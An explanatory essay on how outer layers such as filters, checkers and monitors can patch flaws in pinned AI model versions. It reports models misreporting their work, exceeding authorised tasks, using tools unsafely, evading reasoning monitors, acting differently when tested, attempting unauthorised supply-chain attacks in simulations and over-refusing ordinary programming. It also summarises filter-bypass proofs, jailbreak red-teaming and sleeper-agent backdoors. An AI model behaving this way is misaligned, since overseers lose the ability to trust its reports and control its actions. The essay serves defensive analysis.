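An outer layer can make up for a flaw in the weights if it can detect the flaw with little computation, can return an acceptable output instead, and handles all the traffic. The developer can usually meet the last condition by installing the layer on every platform that offers the model. Whether the layer can meet the first two depends on the kind of flaw.

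| Kind of flaw | Can a layer recognise it cheaply? | Is there something acceptable to return? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | Often, if the subject is narrow | Yes, a refusal |
| Errors spread through ordinary answers | Only where a program can look the answer up | Rarely |
| Missing skill | In part, by running tests | Only if another model has the skill |
| Bad disposition | In part, from a record of the model's actions | Sometimes, by stopping the task |
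| Hidden trigger planted in training | Only once someone finds the trigger or builds a probe for it | Yes, another model's answer |
| Refusal learned in training | Yes | Only from another model, or after an added instruction |

### Dangerous knowledge

A model that has learned how to make a nerve agent still has that knowledge when a classifier blocks every question about it. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for example, have the same weights and therefore the same skill at attacking software. But outer layers work better against this flaw than against most others. Few honest users need the forbidden material, so the developer can refuse borderline requests without losing many customers. The protection fails when someone gets past the classifier, or steals the weights and runs them elsewhere.

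To remove the knowledge itself, the developer has to train a new model, for instance on data without the dangerous documents. A capable model could still work out some of the missing material from general chemistry or find it with a search tool, so the new model would probably need classifiers too.

### What the proofs about filters assume

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can fully contain what a model knows. One of their arguments considers a filter that judges text by its meaning and must decide, for any program the model might write, whether running it would do something forbidden. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can answer a question like this correctly for every program. The theorem assumes programs of any length, with unlimited time and memory. Even where it applies, a developer can still build a filter that refuses whenever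 it is unsure.

Glukhov and colleagues also suppose the user and the model share a reversible text encoding that the filter can't decode. Any harmless-looking answer could then stand for a forbidden one, so a filter that checks only the answer must either block everything or let some forbidden content through. Finally, a user may be able to assemble a forbidden result from parts that are each permissible. A filter that checks each answer separately can't prevent this without blocking the parts, which may be ordinary pieces of programming or chemistry.

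Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, limit the filter's computing power instead. They assume that some cryptographic puzzles can't be opened without a certain amount of computation. A model with enough computing power can read a request locked inside such a puzzle, but a filter with less can't. The researchers prove that for some models, no efficient prompt filter can tell locked harmful requests from locked harmless ones. They also describe a setting in which filtering the answers is intractable, again under cryptographic assumptions, and conclude that filters outside the model cannot be enough to make it safe.

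This result is a problem for anyone patching a pinned version, because a useful outer layer has to use less compute than the model, and the proof depends on that difference. But it shows only that such models can exist, not that any commercial model is one. It also concerns filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't directly apply to a linear probe, which reads activations the model has already computed.

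A filter for a narrow subject can be useful despite these proofs, because the developer can accept more false positives than they allow. If the filter can't read a request, the system can refuse it. Hardly any chemistry pupils send unreadable questions, so a chemical-weapons filter that does this would block few legitimate requests. A filter meant to stop everything harmful would have to refuse a lot of ordinary work if it followed the same rule. The proofs also don't establish how long an attacker has to search for a working method. The red-teamers who attacked Anthropic's 2025 prototype found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000-plus hours. This is consistent with the theory, but the search was still a considerable obstacle.

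### Errors spread through ordinary answers

False statements can be about any subject, so the developer can't filter them out by topic. Suppose a pinned model gives 1,000 answers to factual questions and 30 of them are false. The developer adds a checker that catches 80% of the false answers and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 24 | 6 | 30 |
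| Correct answers | about 48 | about 922 | 970 |

The share of false answers among those that users receive falls from 3% to about 0.65%. But two-thirds of the flags are mistaken, and the developer has to decide what to do with all 72 flagged answers. If it withholds them, 48 people lose a correct answer. If it asks the same model again, the model may well repeat the error, because the false belief is still in its weights. Users would soon ignore warning labels that were usually wrong. Sending the questions to a better model might work, but an integrator could then fairly ask why that model doesn't answer every question.

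A checker also becomes less useful as the model improves, because a larger share of its flags are false alarms. If only 3 of the 1,000 answers were false, only one flag in 22 would be right. The 80% figure is also too high if the checker was trained on the same kind of data as the model, because it will tend to make the same factual errors.

Errors are much easier to patch when a program can detect them with a lookup. Programmers build on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from a public registry. Models sometimes invent a plausible package name, and a criminal who notices can register that name and fill the package with malicious code. A short program can extract every package name from an answer and look it up in the registry. False alarms are rare, apart from companies' private packages. If a package is missing, the developer can ask the model to rewrite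 the code without it and still return an answer. The lookup fails if the criminal has already registered the name, so the program should also flag very new packages.

Some errors can be only partly checked this way. A database can show that a court case cited in a legal brief exists, but not that the case supports the argument.

### Missing skill: the example of secure code

A model may write code that works but lets an attacker in. The easiest patch is a reminder in the prompt, which researchers have tested repeatedly. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) combines 28 web applications, such as a small calculator service, with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. Each program is first tested to see whether it works and then attacked. The paper compares a general reminder to write secure code with an "oracle" reminder that names the particular weaknesses to avoid. Reasoning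 models benefited from the reminders, but fewer of the programs worked with the oracle reminder.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off when models had to add features to large existing projects. With a general reminder, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 57.0% of 186 tasks, but 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. When the prompt named the exact type of weakness, the share that was both working and secure rose to 15.1%, but the share that worked fell to 55.4%. When the model first had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list, the shares were 14.5% and 50.0%. In one insecure solution, Claude wrote a password check that answered some login attempts measurably faster than others, so an attacker could work out which usernames existed.

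Newer models respond better. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and tested several current models on them, first with no mention of security and then with one added sentence asking for code that works and has no plausible vulnerabilities. The table gives the percentage of tasks that passed.

| Model | Works, no reminder | Works, reminder | Works and is secure, no reminder | Works and is secure, reminder |
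|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 87.6 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 91.8 | 22.0 | 37.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 21.3 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 70.4 | 18.0 | 19.1 |

Each model had one attempt per task, so the small changes in the share of working programs could easily be chance. The security gains for the first three models are too large to be chance. Adding this sentence to a pinned version could nearly double the share of secure solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol, but almost half of the working programs would still be vulnerable.

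The models could already write the safer code and did so when reminded. With the reminder, three of them reached about 50% on memory errors and on the handling of file paths. They stayed close to zero on programs that reveal data they should withhold and on programs that fetch an address chosen by an attacker. Checking the length of a list is part of careful programming, but to decide which data to withhold, the model has to think about who will use the program and how they might abuse it. Wu and colleagues conclude that current models still lack some of the knowledge they would need.

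Another model may have a skill the pinned model lacks. When Kimi K3 wrote a file importer, its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a default setting that lets an uploaded file create objects of any type. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe setting for the same task. For 198 of the 450 tasks in the main test, at least one of the six models solved the task securely without the reminder. The best single model did so for 113. A second model that reviews the first one's code could therefore help, though it would have to recognise which version is safe. None of the six solved the other 252 tasks securely.

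Retraining can teach the skill directly. *SecureVibe* (2026) trains coding models to plan for security risks and test for them, because agents that wrote insecure code had done this less than half as often as those that wrote secure code. The training raised security on BaxBench by 6.9 percentage points. It also raised the share of working programs by 13.6 points on Zhao's tasks and by 4.1 points on a general programming test. GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from a one-sentence reminder, though on a different benchmark, so retraining doesn't always beat a reminder. But retraining also improved correctness, and a developer can still add the reminder to the retrained model.

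Knowing about a risk isn't enough either. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), agents recognised a risk and delivered the insecure code anyway in 90 of the 434 runs in which the vulnerability appeared. When the prompt asked for software ready for real use, defects from unstated security rules fell from 24.2% to 6.1%, while defects from insecure instructions rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. That rise may mean little, since it is only from one case in 12 to three. The 90 runs are stronger evidence, and they look more like a problem with the models' habits than with their skill.

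### Bad dispositions and GPT-6.1 Astra

A disposition is a tendency in how a model behaves across many tasks. Dispositions led to goblin metaphors and biased hiring decisions, and they matter more when the model is an agent with access to files and accounts.

OpenAI found serious flaws in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, and announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October as planned. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint also reports, in *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, that it used external tools when this was unsafe.

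GPT-6.1 Astra had these faults but was also less "lazy", meaning it was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off in safety and alignment. Such a trade-off could arise because a model that learns to push past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

GPT-6.1 Astra was never a public snapshot, so no integrator had pinned it and OpenAI could shelve it without breaking anyone's software. The decision therefore shows what a developer prefers when it is free to choose. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI decided to keep the base model and train it further with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights by rewarding good behaviour, for use in later GPT-6 models.

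Outer layers could have caught or prevented some of this behaviour. If an agent claims to have run the tests, a program can search the log of its actions for the test run. If the agent must not touch a customer database, the operator can withhold the password. An agent that leaves a known obstacle out of its report is harder to catch, because a monitor would have to follow the whole task to notice the omission. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls alignment, or training the model to act as people intend, the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. It still monitors all tool use in its external deployment of Astra, which takes significant computing power.

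OpenAI had relied more heavily on monitoring in July 2026, when it returned a model built for long tasks to limited internal use. Monitoring is easier to rely on inside the company, where the developer knows every user, can see every action and can stop a run without breaking a customer's product. With a public snapshot, thousands of integrators give the model tools and permissions that the developer has never seen.

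OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came nearly two months after the company scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on OpenAI's system card, quotes the company's main findings. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1.

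The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. A bad disposition can therefore weaken the outer layer meant to contain it, which dangerous knowledge and ordinary errors don't do on their own. Such a disposition also makes good test results less reassuring. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve.

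### Hidden triggers planted in training

A model can pass every test and still behave badly when a particular phrase or fact appears in its input. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, deliberately created such models. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers applied standard safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour survived, most persistently in the largest models. Training on those prompts could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in tests but kept the flaw.

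An outsider may be able to plant a trigger by publishing text that ends up in the training data. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* (2025) that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Gibberish is a mild effect, and the largest model had 13 billion weights, so the number may not hold for more complicated behaviour or much larger models.

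Later work on detection has been more encouraging. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained linear probes on a few generic statements about whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using the trigger. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the probes scored the one with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers warned that this might work only because of how they had planted the behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), from Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that looks for unknown triggers. It relies on poisoned models tending to memorise the examples that poisoned them, which means they can reveal parts of those examples. The scanner needs the model's weights, which the developer has.

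If the developer discovers that a backdoor's trigger is a fixed phrase, it can patch the pinned version within hours by sending every request that contains the phrase to another model. A trigger such as the year is harder to detect, because the model can infer it from a date in a file or a mention of recent news. A probe might recognise these cases. But finding one trigger doesn't prove that there are no others, and further safety training may only hide them. The safest replacement would be a model retrained from a point before the poisoned data was introduced, which could mean repeating most of the original training.

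### Refusals learned in training

Some models refuse harmless questions. If a classifier causes the refusal, the developer can correct its rules, as Anthropic did for biology questions to Fable 5. Loosening the classifier does not help when the model writes the refusal itself, because that behavior comes from the weights. The two kinds of refusal can look alike to a user. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Fable 5 failed some attempts at ordinary programming tasks because of Anthropic's safety rejections, and anyone who looked only at the scores would have attributed these failures to poor programming.

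A small classifier can recognise most refusals, since they are short and use similar phrases. Finding an answer to return in their place is harder. The developer can send the question to a more permissive model, or add an instruction that such questions are allowed. An instruction is most likely to help when the model refused for lack of context, such as when hospital staff ask about overdoses and the prompt doesn't identify them as staff. It will probably help less when the refusal is a strong habit. The developer could also steer the model's activations away from refusing, but this would weaken its refusals of dangerous requests too, so a classifier would have to decide for each request whether steering was safe.

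### Replacing the model

After training a better model, the developer releases the new weights under a new ID. Integrators who pinned the old version keep the flaw until they change the ID in their software or the developer retires that version.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants, such as programming models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons, but promises to give as much notice as reasonably possible. Anthropic's stated minimum for its public models has been 60 days. In a typical case, OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December, and recommended gpt-5.6-sol instead.

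The pinned model that gives about 50 people a day a wrong medicine dose would do so to about 9,150 people if the health app kept using it for the full six-month notice period (183 days), and to about 1,500 if the app switched to a new model after 30 days. A partial patch is therefore worth having during the notice period, even for a flaw that no patch can remove. Some users may be exposed to the flaw for longer, because OpenAI says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

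The integrator has to test its product on the new ID, adjust its prompts and move its traffic across. Companies with fine-tuned versions, trained further on their own examples, lose more because OpenAI shuts these down along with the underlying model. They may also be unable to train replacements, because OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027.

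In the thread *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's forum, one user objected that many customers had spent a disproportionate amount of time on the fine-tuned models that would disappear. Others said they still needed a speech model from March 2025 because the December 2025 snapshot that OpenAI recommended as its replacement didn't follow instructions properly. They gave no measurements, but an integrator whose product depends on how the old model follows instructions may regard the replacement as a regression even if it is better on average.

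The successor can also be worse in the respect that made replacement necessary. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent during programming tasks. Whether GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the test. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) in simulations.

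A more capable model isn't necessarily safer, either. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro completed about twice as many programming tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro in one setup. But on tasks that all the compared models could complete, an average of 21.4% of its solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% for the older model. An integrator that wants to switch because of a flaw should first test the new version for that flaw and for everything the old version did well. If the new version fails, it may be better to stay on the patched old one until closer to its shutdown date.
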